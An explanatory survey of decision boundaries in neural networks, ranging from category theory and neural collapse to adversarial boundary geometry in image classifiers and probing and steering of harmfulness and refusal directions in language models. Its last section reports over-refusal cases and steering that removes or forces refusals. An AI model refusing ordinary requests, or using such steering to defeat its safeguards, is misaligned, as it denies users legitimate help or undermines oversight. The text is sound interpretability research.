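In a simple case, x follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, within each of two equally likely categories, with means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1. An input at x belongs to the second category with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). For two categories, F_cat is the squared slope of P divided by P(1 − P). The slope here is 2P(1 − P), so F_cat = 4P(1 − P).

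| x | P | F_cat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.01 |

F_cat is highest at the boundary, x = 0, where a small step changes the probability of each category most. At x = 2 the category is almost certain, so a small step barely changes these probabilities.

Suppose that only the inputs x = 0 and x = 2 occur, equally often, and that the network has a total sensitivity of 20 to divide between them. With 10 at each, the two ratios F_cat/F_code add up to 0.107. The sum is smallest, at 0.080, with about 15.8 at the boundary (x = 0) and 4.2 at x = 2. The network therefore loses a quarter less information by representing x = 2 more coarsely.

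The best division depends on what limits the network. With a fixed total, as here, F_code should be proportional to the square root of F_cat. If the network is instead limited in how much information its representation can hold about x, F_code should be proportional to F_cat itself. In both cases, the representation is most stretched where the category is most sensitive to x.

How common each category is also affects the boundary. If the category centred at 1 makes up only a tenth of cases, the boundary moves from 0 to ln(9)/2, or about 1.10, and the peak of F_cat moves with it. The boundary is now beyond the rare category's mean, so the classifier mislabels about 54% of that category. This rule still gives the best overall accuracy, with errors on 7% of all cases, compared with 16% for a boundary at 0.

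F_cat doesn't always peak at the boundary. If the second category has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, and the categories are still equally common, F_cat rises from about 0.51 at the relevant boundary (x ≈ 0.24) to a peak of about 0.70 at x ≈ 0.81. The narrower category thins out faster and faster as x increases, so the odds keep changing more steeply beyond the boundary. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show that for two Gaussian categories like these, the peak shifts towards the wider one. They describe the shift as typically small, although here it is more than half the narrower category's standard deviation.

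### Tests in trained networks

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained a small network with two hidden layers of 32 units, the second of them noisy, on three overlapping Gaussian categories in a plane. After training, F_code was highest along the boundaries between categories. At each boundary, the representation was most sensitive to steps straight across it. The theory predicts this because a step along the boundary leaves the odds between the two categories unchanged.

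They then tested a classifier with two hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They used a second network, trained to compress and reconstruct digits, to generate a series of 31 images between a 4 and a 9. Averaged over ten training runs, F_code peaked where the classifier's answer changed from 4 to 9. They found the same for a series from 1 to 7 and in a network with four hidden layers.

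These experiments support the general pattern more than the exact theory. The formula assumes that the network is wide, its noise is small, and a few underlying features determine the category. It also describes an optimum for the whole data distribution, but the networks learned from limited samples. The displaced peak is a result about the data, and the experiments with trained networks did not test for it separately.

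The argument also depends on noise. Without it, any representation that keeps different inputs distinct preserves all the category information, however unevenly it is stretched. Most trained networks run without noise, but developers often add some during training. Dropout, a common method, switches off units at random, which penalises representations that a small disturbance could push across a boundary.

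### Neural collapse

A second theory starts from a training set that the network has already learned to classify perfectly. Cross-entropy loss is still above zero at that point, because the network never assigns a probability of exactly 100%, so further training can keep changing the representations. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a pattern that appears late in such training and named it neural collapse. It has four properties:

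- The final-layer representations of the training examples in each class gather at their class mean.
- The class means, measured from the average of all of them, become equally long and spread apart at equal angles, as widely as possible.
- The readout's weights for each class point in the same direction as that class's mean.
- The readout picks the class whose mean is nearest to the representation.

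With two classes, the class means point in opposite directions. With three they are 120 degrees apart, and with ten about 96 degrees. In general, the cosine of the angle between any two of K means is −1/(K − 1).

The nearest-mean rule follows from the second and third properties. Let h be a representation and m the mean of one class, both measured from the overall average. The squared distance between them is

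|h − m|² = |h|² − 2h·m + |m|²

The term |h|² is the same for every class, and so is |m|² because the means have equal length. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest h·m. If the readout's weights are proportional to m and its constants are the same for every class, the class with the nearest mean also gets the highest score.

For example, three class means might be at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). For a representation at (0.4, 0.3), the dot products with these means are 0.40, 0.06 and −0.46, and the squared distances are 0.45, 1.13 and 2.17, so both measures rank the classes in the same order. The boundary between two classes is halfway between their means, so every fully collapsed training example has the same margin in this space, about 0.87.

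A simplified argument explains why the examples gather at their mean. Suppose there are only two classes, and two examples of one class score higher for that class than for the other by 1 and 3. Their losses are 0.313 and 0.049, an average of 0.181. If both had the average gap of 2, each loss would be 0.127. With a fixed readout, moving both examples to their mean therefore lowers the average loss, because the harder example's loss falls by more than the easier one's rises. This assumes that the network can put each training example's representation anywhere.

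The even spacing depends on symmetry between classes. If every class has the same number of examples and the network can fit them all equally well, training doesn't favor placing any pair of class means closer together than another. Unequal class sizes break this symmetry, and the means of rare classes can move closer together. Full collapse also requires long training after the network has stopped making errors on the training set, some limit on the size of the weights or representations, and at least K − 1 dimensions in the final layer. It is impossible if identical inputs have different labels, because those inputs share one representation, which can't equal two different class means.

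Language models usually violate several of these conditions. They have far more possible tokens than dimensions in their final representation, some tokens are much more common than others, and the same text can continue in many different ways.

### Where the two theories differ

Both theories predict large differences between categories and small ones within them, but they differ on ambiguous inputs. In the example with two equal bell curves, an input at x = 0.20 has about a 60% chance of belonging to the second category. According to Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, the best network outputs that probability and represents nearby inputs finely. But if the training set contains an example at 0.20 with the first label and one at 0.21 with the second, full collapse would put the two at opposite means. The network would then be nearly certain about each and place a boundary in the narrow gap between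 them, fitting an accident of the sample.

Neural collapse describes only the training examples, so it doesn't determine what happens to an input halfway between a 4 and a 9, whereas the information theory is mainly about such inputs. The theories also differ on how much similarity between classes should matter. Under full collapse, the mean for 4 is as far from the mean for 9 as from the mean for 1, even though people and classifiers confuse 4 with 9 more often than with 1.

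The digit experiments don't decide between the two predictions, because a partly collapsed network would also show a jump in its representation between 4 and 9. A stronger test would compare networks trained on categories with different amounts of overlap, or check whether the peak shifts towards the wider category, which neural collapse gives no reason to expect. In practice, a network might show both patterns to some degree, depending on how ambiguous its data are and how long it trains. The difference also matters for unfamiliar inputs, since collapse removes differences within a class that could help to identify them.

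### Digit counts in language models

Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, looked for stretching in language models where written numbers gain a digit. He tested five instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini) and the base version of Llama-3-8B, which isn't trained to follow instructions. He put each number from 4 to 20 into four sentences, such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", averaged each number's representations across the sentences, and measured the distance between every pair of numbers.

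He then compared two predictions of these distances. The continuous prediction is the difference between the two numbers' logarithms, which reflects how people and language models tend to treat 8 and 9 as more alike than 1 and 2. The categorical prediction adds 1 to that difference if exactly one of the numbers has a single digit. With natural logarithms, the continuous prediction is 0.12 for 8 and 9 and 0.11 for 9 and 10, while the categorical prediction is 0.12 and 1.11. He scored each prediction by its rank correlation with the measured distances, which is 1 if both put all the pairs in the same order.

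The categorical prediction did better in all six models, at every one of the 15 to 23 layers per model used in the main test. The average improvement was modest at 10 but much larger at 100.

| Model | Improvement at 10 | Improvement at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.023 | 0.319 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.032 | 0.305 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.060 | 0.268 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.063 | 0.279 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.035 | 0.162 |
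| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.087 | 0.476 |

When Cacioli put an artificial boundary at 15, the continuous prediction did better in every model. With the boundary at 150, the categorical prediction gained only 0.012 to 0.042. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step elsewhere in the range. So the stretching is real and specific to these places, at least in models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters.

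Cacioli connects the long step from 9 to 10 with the peak in Fisher information that Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal predict. The match is loose because their theory concerns ambiguous inputs and a category that the network learns to report. No number is partly one-digit and partly two-digit, and nobody trained these models specifically to report digit counts. The result resembles categorical perception but doesn't test the theory's explanation of it.

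When Cacioli asked models whether a number had one digit or two, only Gemma and Qwen switched their answer near 10. He concludes that the other models have the geometry of a category without explicit knowledge of it, but their failures can have other causes. Mistral mostly chose an answer by its position in the list, and Phi performed at chance even when asked which of two numbers was larger, so their answers are weak evidence of what they represent.

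A stretched representation may have little influence on the decision at the layer where the stretching is easiest to see. Cacioli found the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers at several layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and added it to the representations. At layer 5, this changed the model's confidence about which of two numbers was larger by 0.621, about 70 times the effect of a random direction. At layer 16, where the stretching was much clearer, the change was only 0.018. The experiment covered one model and one task, and a different kind of intervention might have had more effect at the later layers.

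### Learned category or input format

Cacioli attributes the stretching mainly to the format of the input. A language model receives text through a tokeniser, which splits it into tokens. Gemma and Qwen receive 9 as one token and 10 as two, so the input changes abruptly at the boundary. He supports this explanation with a comparison to temperatures, which people describe as "hot" or "cold" even though 21 and 23 degrees have the same format. In all six models, adding a boundary at about 22 degrees made the prediction worse.

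That comparison is weaker than it looks. The line between hot and cold is vague and depends on context, as Cacioli acknowledges. The temperatures also ran from −20 to 100, so their written format changed too, including a minus sign and extra digits. Finding no effect at 22 degrees doesn't show that a sharp, well-learned category would produce no effect.

The strongest evidence against a pure format explanation comes from Llama-3. Its tokeniser turns 9, 10, 99 and 100 into one token each, so the number of tokens doesn't change at either boundary. Yet both versions of Llama-3 show the stretching, and they have the largest proportional increases between 10 and 100. Cacioli suggests that the change in the number of characters is enough to cause it, but the network receives only token numbers, such as 24 for 9 and 605 for 10, and uses them only to look up lists of activations that it learned in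 training. Any similarity in how it represents two-digit numbers must therefore come from how those tokens appear in text.

The base version of Llama-3 shows that the pattern doesn't require instruction tuning, but that model had already learned from a huge amount of text. Cacioli says the pattern probably comes from the statistics of digit strings in that text. Writers use one-digit and two-digit numbers in different contexts, and learning this difference can help a model predict the next token, even without explicit training on digits. A learned distinction is therefore the better explanation for Llama-3, while learning and token format could both contribute in the other four models.

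Cacioli also replaced the numbers with invented words such as "glorp" and "blicket", and the results suggest that order alone contributes little. When the prompt gave the words' order, the categorical prediction improved on the continuous one by only 0.004 to 0.017. He proposes separating format from learning directly by encoding the same numbers with different tokenisers. Testing an untrained network would also help, because any stretching there would have to come from the format and the network's design.

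## Measured boundaries in the input space of image classifiers

To measure how far an image has to change before a network labels it differently, researchers alter the image in tiny steps and check the label after each one. Stretching in the network's representations doesn't reveal this distance.

### Locating a boundary

The simplest method for locating a decision boundary starts with two images that have different labels and repeatedly halves the interval between them. Suppose a classifier labels one image "cat" and the other "dog". The researcher blends them equally and checks the label. If the classifier labels the blend "cat", there must be a boundary between the blend and the dog image, so the next blend is one quarter cat and three quarters dog. Ten checks locate a boundary crossing to within 1/1,024 of the distance between the two images.

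Halving finds a boundary crossing in one chosen direction, which is usually not the nearest crossing. To estimate an image's margin, researchers search for the smallest change that alters the label. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) look for the nearest point where the two highest scores tie. They tested a network that distinguishes ships from planes using 200 numbers that summarise each image. Such a search can find a crossing that is only locally the nearest, so the distance it finds is an upper bound on the margin. Several algorithms almost always reached the same point, which suggests that the bound was usually tight.

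Some quicker methods are less reliable. One estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the gap between the scores by the rate at which the gap shrinks at the image, assuming that rate stays constant all the way. This is exact for a linear readout, but in the ship and plane network it gave about half the true distance for images very close to the boundary, and a twentieth or less for some images further away. Moving in the direction that shrank the gap fastest at the image until the label changed worked much better. The crossing was on average only 1.06 times as far away as the nearest one found, although for 7% of images the path left the range of valid images before it reached a boundary.

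Another common method searches within a fixed radius for the altered image that most favours a wrong label. For one image of a ship, this method found an altered image 0.494 away, although the decision boundary was at most 0.178 away. Taking 0.494 as the margin would have made the network seem much more robust than it was.

### Problems with two-dimensional pictures

Many pictures of decision boundaries are projections, which flatten a high-dimensional space onto a page. Points that are far apart can land in the same place. For example, a projection that keeps only the first two of three coordinates puts both (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 5) at (0, 0), even if they have different labels. Distances on the page are therefore unreliable, and a point on the page doesn't correspond to any single input.

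A slice avoids this problem by showing only the inputs that lie on one plane through the space. Paiton and colleagues draw slices that contain an image and two directions that change its label, so distances within each picture are correct. But a slice leaves out everything on either side of it. If a boundary runs parallel to the slice at a distance of 0.1, the picture doesn't show it, even though it is very close.

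### Nearby boundaries in many directions

Paiton and colleagues measured how many different directions from an image reach a decision boundary within a short distance. They tested two network designs, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each in one version with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. The images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. They selected 100 test images, ten from each class, that the networks labelled correctly.

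For each image, the researchers searched for the shortest change that altered the label, then for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, and continued until they had 50 directions, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. If the only boundary were a single flat surface, the search would stop after the first direction, because any step at right angles to it would run parallel to the surface. The other crossings must therefore come from bends in the boundary or from borders with other classes.

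The search found 50 directions for every image. The table shows how many of the 100 images changed label within a given distance along the first and tenth directions for ResNet-50. The counts are calculated from the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report.

| Distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
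|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over an image, would alter each pixel value by only about one of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. In the ordinary network, a change of this size moved 89 images across the boundary even in the tenth-best direction. Adversarial training moved the boundary much further away but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.25% to 90.83%.

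The boundary could still be far away between these directions. Suppose 50 flat boundaries are at right angles to one another, each 0.1 from the image. In the direction at equal angles to all 50, the boundary is 0.1 × √50, or about 0.71, away. To test for gaps like this, Paiton and colleagues sampled 100 random directions in the space spanned by the first two directions, then the first three, and so on, and used bisection to find where each crossed the boundary. The distance grew smoothly and ever more slowly as they added directions, and the boundary was only occasionally much further away between the chosen directions than along them.

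However, they counted a crossing only if it was at a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. This excluded up to 60% of the sampled directions in the ordinary network and up to 40% in the adversarially trained one. The excluded crossings were probably further away on average, so the results may make the boundary look closer than it is across the whole space. Fifty directions are also less than 2% of the 3,072 available, and the search selected them for their short distance to the boundary.

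These results still count against two earlier explanations of adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2014 that adversarial examples occupy isolated pockets, and Yu and colleagues attributed them in 2019 to sharp spikes in the boundary that reach towards an image. If either explanation were right, the boundary should usually be much further away in directions between the chosen directions. Paiton and colleagues found the boundary nearby across a large, continuous range of directions, which supports the view of Goodfellow and others that adversarial examples fill broad regions.

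### The effect of training method

With ordinary training, ResNet-50 and WideResNet had almost the same distances to their boundaries. With adversarial training, WideResNet's boundaries were further away than ResNet-50's, but this difference was much smaller than the one between ordinary and adversarial training. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method affects the boundary far more than the network's design or accuracy does. However, they compared only two related designs, with one training run for each version. They also did five training runs of each kind on the MNIST digits, and the results varied less between runs than between images.

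Adversarial training also changed which classes lay nearby. Paiton and colleagues recorded the new label at each of the 50 crossings and calculated the entropy of these labels, which is higher when the labels are spread more evenly over the classes. In ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the average entropy from 1.52 to 1.70, with increases for eight of the ten classes. In WideResNet, the average rose less, from 1.59 to 1.66, with increases for six classes. Entropy for cats rose in ResNet-50 but fell in WideResNet. Paiton and colleagues interpret the more even spread as a sign that nearness in the input space reflects similarity of meaning less closely after adversarial training. Entropy is weak evidence for this because it measures how evenly the labels are spread, not how similar the new classes are to the original.

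The length of a change also does not show how noticeable it is to a person. In the adversarially trained network, an image of a ship altered by 1.12 could pass for a car at first glance, while an image of a horse altered by 1.2 was still clearly a horse.

### Curvature

Curvature measures how sharply a line or surface bends. A circle of radius 10 has a curvature of 0.1, and a straight line has a curvature of 0. A surface can bend differently in different directions. For example, a cylinder of radius 10 has a curvature of 0.1 around its circumference and 0 along its length. These two values are its principal curvatures. The boundary of a classifier with 3,072 inputs has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point. Paiton and colleagues treat curvature as positive where the boundary bows towards the image and negative where it bows away.

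*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) measured the principal curvatures of the decision boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in two small networks. Most were close to zero, so the boundary was nearly flat in most directions. It curved clearly in only a few, and those curvatures were more often negative than positive. The same few directions recurred across images. The researchers found the most curved directions near 100 training images, and the boundary also curved strongly along those directions near other images.

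They then took the 200 most curved shared directions and measured how much of various changes lay within them. For random noise, the part within these directions was 25% as long as the whole change, about what chance predicts for 200 out of 3,072 dimensions (√(200/3,072) ≈ 0.26). For the difference between two ordinary images it was only 10% in one of the networks, but for adversarial changes 64%. Noise within these directions was also much more likely to change the network's label than the same amount of noise outside them.

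Paiton and colleagues question how earlier studies calculated curvature. They tested two published formulas on spheres, where the right answer is known. For a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10, every curvature should be 0.1, but one formula had an average error of about 150,000 and the other 0.01. One false zero among the ten values would produce the smaller error, and a single false zero would hardly matter among the many values for a whole image. Fawzi and colleagues print the formula with the larger error. It becomes correct if one of its vectors is first scaled to length 1, and Paiton and colleagues accept that earlier calculations may have been right for the cases studied.

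Their own measurements agree with the main finding of Fawzi and colleagues. Standard curvature formulas don't work at the creases that rectified linear units produce, so the researchers trained versions of ResNet-50 with a smooth activation function instead. They measured curvature at ten boundary crossings for each of 50 images. The boundary was more curved in the directions where it was closest than in random ones. It was also more curved between an image and its adversarial example than between two test images. Adversarial training flattened the boundary in both places, especially close to the images. The pattern was similar in WideResNet, but they tested only ten images there because the calculation was so computationally demanding.

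### Whether a class forms one region

The "far" region of the near/far network was in two separate pieces. An image classifier's "ship" region could also be in many pieces, perhaps a small one around each group of training images. A region is connected if a continuous path inside it joins any two of its points.

Fawzi and colleagues looked for paths between images with the same label along which the label never changes. They used a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their method first tries the straight line between the two images. If part of the line has a different label, it moves the midpoint by the smallest change that restores the label, then repeats the procedure on each half. They found a path for all 1,000 pairs of ordinary images they tried. They also succeeded with 1,000 pairs in which one image came from another class and had been altered to get the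 shared label, and with 1,000 pairs in which one image was random noise altered to get that label. Paths therefore connected ordinary images of a class even to images that look nothing like it.

These regions are not convex, because a straight line between two points in a region can leave it. A random mixture of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually did not. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tested whole lines in their ship and plane network and found that 89% of the straight lines between correctly classified ships in the test set stayed entirely in the ship region. They could also link every pair of ships by a chain of lines that stayed in the region. The 80% and 89% figures are not comparable, because the first is for single mixtures in a network with many classes and the second is for whole lines in a network with two.

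A connected region can still have a hole through it. In a flat ring, a path joins any two points, but a loop around the hole can't shrink to a point without leaving the ring. A region is simply connected if it is connected and every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. Even with more dimensions, some loops may not shrink. In three-dimensional space, for example, a loop around an endless straight wire can't shrink to a point without crossing the wire.

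Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested 1,000 loops in each of six ImageNet classifiers. Each loop joined four images with the same label, and their program tried to stretch a surface across it, like a soap film on a wire frame, without leaving the region with that label. The program built the surface from small patches. If a patch contained points with the wrong label, the program divided it into four and moved the new corners back into the region if necessary. It accepted a patch when every point on a test grid had the right label, or when all four corners did and the patch was smaller than about half a brightness level per pixel. It filled all 6,000 loops.

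The number of patches needed to fill a loop varied widely, averaging 4,462 for Swin-T and 24,248 for DenseNet-121. In a separate experiment with CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the program filled all 2,000 loops in trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights. The unfilled loops don't prove that the untrained networks' regions have holes, because a search can run out of steps before it finds a surface that exists. The researchers also had to adjust the untrained networks' scores, because one network otherwise gave all 10,000 test images the same label.

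Swaminathan and Akgün checked their method on an artificial region with a known hole. The program correctly failed to fill a loop around the hole when the hole's radius was at least half a brightness level, but it missed holes with a radius of a quarter of a level or less. They also rechecked two of the accepted surfaces at 8,450 points and found six points with the wrong label, all in the smallest patches. The results are good evidence against large holes around the tested loops, but they can't rule out small ones. They also tested only one loop per class for each classifier, through images that the classifier had already given the same label.

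A region can be connected and have no holes even though almost all of it lies close to its boundary. In a solid ball in 3,072 dimensions, for example, the points more than 1% of the radius from the surface make up only 0.99^3,072 of the volume, or about 4 parts in 100 trillion. The short distances that Paiton and colleagues measured are therefore no reason to think that a class consists of scattered fragments.

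### Boundary volume as a measure of complexity

Boundary volume is the amount of boundary in a given part of the input space, whereas curvature describes how a boundary bends at one point. Volume is the length of a line in two dimensions and the area of a surface in three. A boundary with many folds has a larger volume than a smooth one, so Burfitt and colleagues use volume to measure boundary complexity. They expected networks with less boundary volume to do better on new images.

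The volume of the region within a small distance ε of a decision boundary can be estimated by sampling random points and counting how many fall inside it. For example, if a straight boundary of length 1 crosses a unit square, about 2% of random points lie within ε = 0.01 of it. For a winding boundary of length 3, the share would be about 6%, provided its folds are not too close together. The accuracy of this count depends on the number of points, not the number of dimensions. With 100,000 points, the chance of a sampling error of 0.01 or more is below 3 in a billion. A larger error can come from the quick adversarial search that decides whether a point is close to the boundary, because the search can miss a nearby crossing and make the estimated volume too small.

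Burfitt and colleagues measured volume around the training images and around points on the boundary between images of different classes, which they located by bisection. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. For each dataset, they varied the dropout rate, the share of units switched off during training, from 0 to 0.5 and trained ten networks at each rate.

In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, the volume around the training images was lowest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. On Fashion MNIST, for instance, this volume was lowest at a rate of about 0.3, and accuracy was highest at 0.3 to 0.4. But the volume between classes generally rose with dropout, even where accuracy improved. In fully connected networks, where every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, the pattern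 varied with the dataset and the training algorithm. On Fashion MNIST, these networks were most accurate when the volume between classes was highest.

The paper's abstract describes boundary volume as inversely proportional to accuracy, a stronger claim than these results support. The results suggest that the volume around the training images could help researchers choose a dropout rate for a convolutional network. But Burfitt and colleagues also trained these networks for longer at higher dropout rates, so dropout may not be the only cause of the changes in volume.

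None of these studies measured the boundaries of a language model or an agent. Halving can't locate a crossing precisely in text, because text changes by whole tokens. A researcher could instead move through a language model's representations, which vary continuously, but the nearest crossing there might be a point that no text produces. Agents add a further difficulty because their actions affect which inputs they receive next, whereas a classifier's labels don't change its test images.

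## Probing and retraining the boundary between harmful and harmless requests

Researchers study how a language model decides which requests to refuse by testing whether its representations separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They also retrain models on selected requests and measure how refusals change.

A model can mistakenly answer a harmful request, or it can refuse a harmless one because it resembles a harmful one, which is known as over-refusal. For example, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama3 model refused to explain how to "strangle" options, an ordinary trading strategy.

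### Building a probe from two averages

A difference-of-means probe needs only two averages. The researcher runs a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through the model, records the representation of each request at one layer and one token, and averages each set. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, write the probe's direction as

v = (m₁ − m₂) / |m₁ − m₂|

where m₁ and m₂ are the two means, and the division scales the direction to length 1.

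Suppose the harmful requests have a mean of (1, 3) and the harmless ones a mean of (1, 1). The difference is (0, 2), which scales to the unit vector (0, 1). The probe scores a representation by its dot product with this vector, which equals the representation's second coordinate. The two means score 3 and 1, and the usual threshold is halfway between them, at 2. A request at (5, 2.4) scores 2.4, so the probe classifies it as harmful. The first coordinate has no effect because the probe gives it zero weight.

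Other rules based on the same averages can classify a request differently. Zhao and colleagues compare angles instead of distances, and assign a request to the class whose mean has the higher cosine similarity with it. The point (5, 2.4) has a cosine similarity of 0.70 with the harmful mean and 0.94 with the harmless one, so their rule would put it in the harmless class. They acknowledge that the best threshold may not be where the two similarities are equal.

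A probe can also pick up differences that have nothing to do with harm. Suppose the first coordinate tracks the length of a request, and the harmful examples happen to be longer, so the harmful mean is (3, 3) and the harmless mean is (1, 1). The direction now weights both coordinates equally, and the threshold is a sum of 4. A long but harmless request at (5, 1.2) has a sum of 6.2, so the probe classifies it as harmful. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reduces this risk by using matched prompts, which differ in the main factor that causes the refusal but are as similar as possible in template, topic and purpose. Probes for evaluation awareness, a model's capacity to tell tests from real use, face the same problem.

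### What steering adds to a probe

As in the studies of calculator use, a model may not act on a distinction that a probe can read, so researchers also steer along the probe's direction and count how many responses change. A large enough disturbance in any direction can change a response, so they need to compare the result with steering by the same amount in a random direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that steering along a harmfulness direction flipped 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's replies and 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's when the models had to judge requests. But when the Llama test was repeated with matched step lengths and a random control, the harmfulness direction flipped no replies. The evidence that this direction affects judgements therefore comes from the Qwen model.

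Another test copies part of one request's representation into that of a similar request and measures how much of the difference in behaviour this transfers. Reblitz-Richardson did this with 42 pairs of requests in OLMo-3-7B, using the directions that best separated moral from neutral text. As the number of copied directions rose from 1 to 16, the share of the difference in moral judgement that was transferred rose from 0.05 to 0.66. For refusal, the share reached 0.27 with three directions and was 0.24 with 16. This suggests that OLMo's representations contain moral information that affects its judgements but has little further effect on its refusals.

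With only 42 pairs, the gap between judgement and refusal is not statistically reliable. The pattern also differs between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, a similar test gave 0.79 for judgement and 0.85 for refusal, so refusal in that model depends on much broader moral content. A probe can therefore work equally well in two models even if the information it detects contributes to refusal in one and has little effect on it in the other.

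### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

Zhao and colleagues studied Llama2-Chat-7B, Llama3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B. They read the representations at the last token of the user's request and again a few tokens later, after the markers that chat software adds to show that the model should respond. Both positions are at or after the end of the request, so the representations there can carry information about all of it.

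Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a probe trained only on such examples could be detecting either harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by examining harmful requests that the models had accepted and harmless ones that they had refused.

At the last token of the request, the representations of requests that the models wrongly accepted or refused were grouped by harmfulness. On average, accepted harmful requests lay closer to other harmful requests, and refused harmless requests lay closer to other harmless ones. At the end of the input, the representations were grouped by whether the model refused. Refused harmless requests lay closer to refused harmful ones, although in Llama2 this appeared only in the later layers.

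Shared phrasing may explain part of the first pattern. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of safe questions that contain alarming words such as "kill". Some of the accepted harmless requests used to compute the harmless mean also came from XSTest. Questions from the same test set tend to resemble each other whether or not a model refuses them.

Zhao and colleagues then calculated a harmfulness direction at the first place and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama2, the cosine between the two directions was about 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees. For comparison, the average cosine with the refusal direction was 0.57 for representations of new requests that the model refused and −0.14 for those it accepted.

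Steering with either direction made Llama3 refuse harmless requests. The harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to 94% at the best layer, and the refusal direction raised it to 100%. In Llama2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction. These rates are approximate because Zhao and colleagues identified refusals by typical phrases. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this method can overcount or undercount refusals. GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered, so its refusal rate was 32.8% by phrase counting but 20.9% according to judges who read the responses. Claude Opus 5 refuses in a more conversational style, and its rate was 7.0% by phrase counting but 11.5% according to the judges.

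Steering along either direction causes refusals, so this experiment can't show that the two directions play different roles. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, the right answer is "No", which is also a typical word in a refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as expected if that direction makes the request seem harmful to the model. Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

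This is good evidence that the directions have different effects, though the researchers applied them to different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token because it had almost no effect when limited to the request. They also had to word the question differently for different models, since some wordings led a model to answer the original request instead.

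The harmfulness directions also varied more by type of harm than the refusal directions did. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other types of harm, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. Refusal seems to be a fairly uniform response, while the representation of harm depends more on the type of harm.

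Later work found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in other models, but showed that the separation depends on the layer and token at which researchers measure it. Chua and colleagues found the two directions in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were close together around layer 12 of 32 and moved apart in later layers. Reblitz-Richardson reports a cosine of 0.16 between the directions in GPT-OSS-20B when the refusal direction came from a later token than the harmfulness direction. When both came from the same token, the cosine was 0.977, partly because the sets of examples used to define them overlapped.

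Chua and colleagues provide evidence that the difference between the harmfulness and refusal directions is not just a result of taking them from different tokens. They calculated a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's responses. At layer 27, the two harmfulness directions lined up with each other, as did the two refusal directions, while harmfulness and refusal were nearly at right angles.

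### Harm that a model represents but does not act on

A model may answer a harmful request because its representation does not mark the request as harmful, or because the representation marks the harm but this does not lead to a refusal. In the first case, the model needs training that teaches it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the second, the representation already separates them, and the decision boundary needs to match that separation. The models that skipped a calculator they needed had the second kind of problem, since they represented the need but did not act on it.

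Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness score, averaged over all layers. Its results give a rough idea of how common each case is. The table shows how often the score was on the correct side of the threshold for requests the models handled wrongly.

| Model | Accepted harmful requests scored as harmful | Refused harmless requests scored as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-Chat-7B | 93.9% | 100% |
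| Llama3-Instruct-8B | 59.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2-Instruct-7B | 54.6% | 91.6% |

In Llama2, nearly all the mistakes seem to arise after the model has distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. In Llama3 and Qwen2, over 40% of the harmful requests that the models accepted scored as harmless, so correcting the link between harm and refusal would not be enough to fix these two models.

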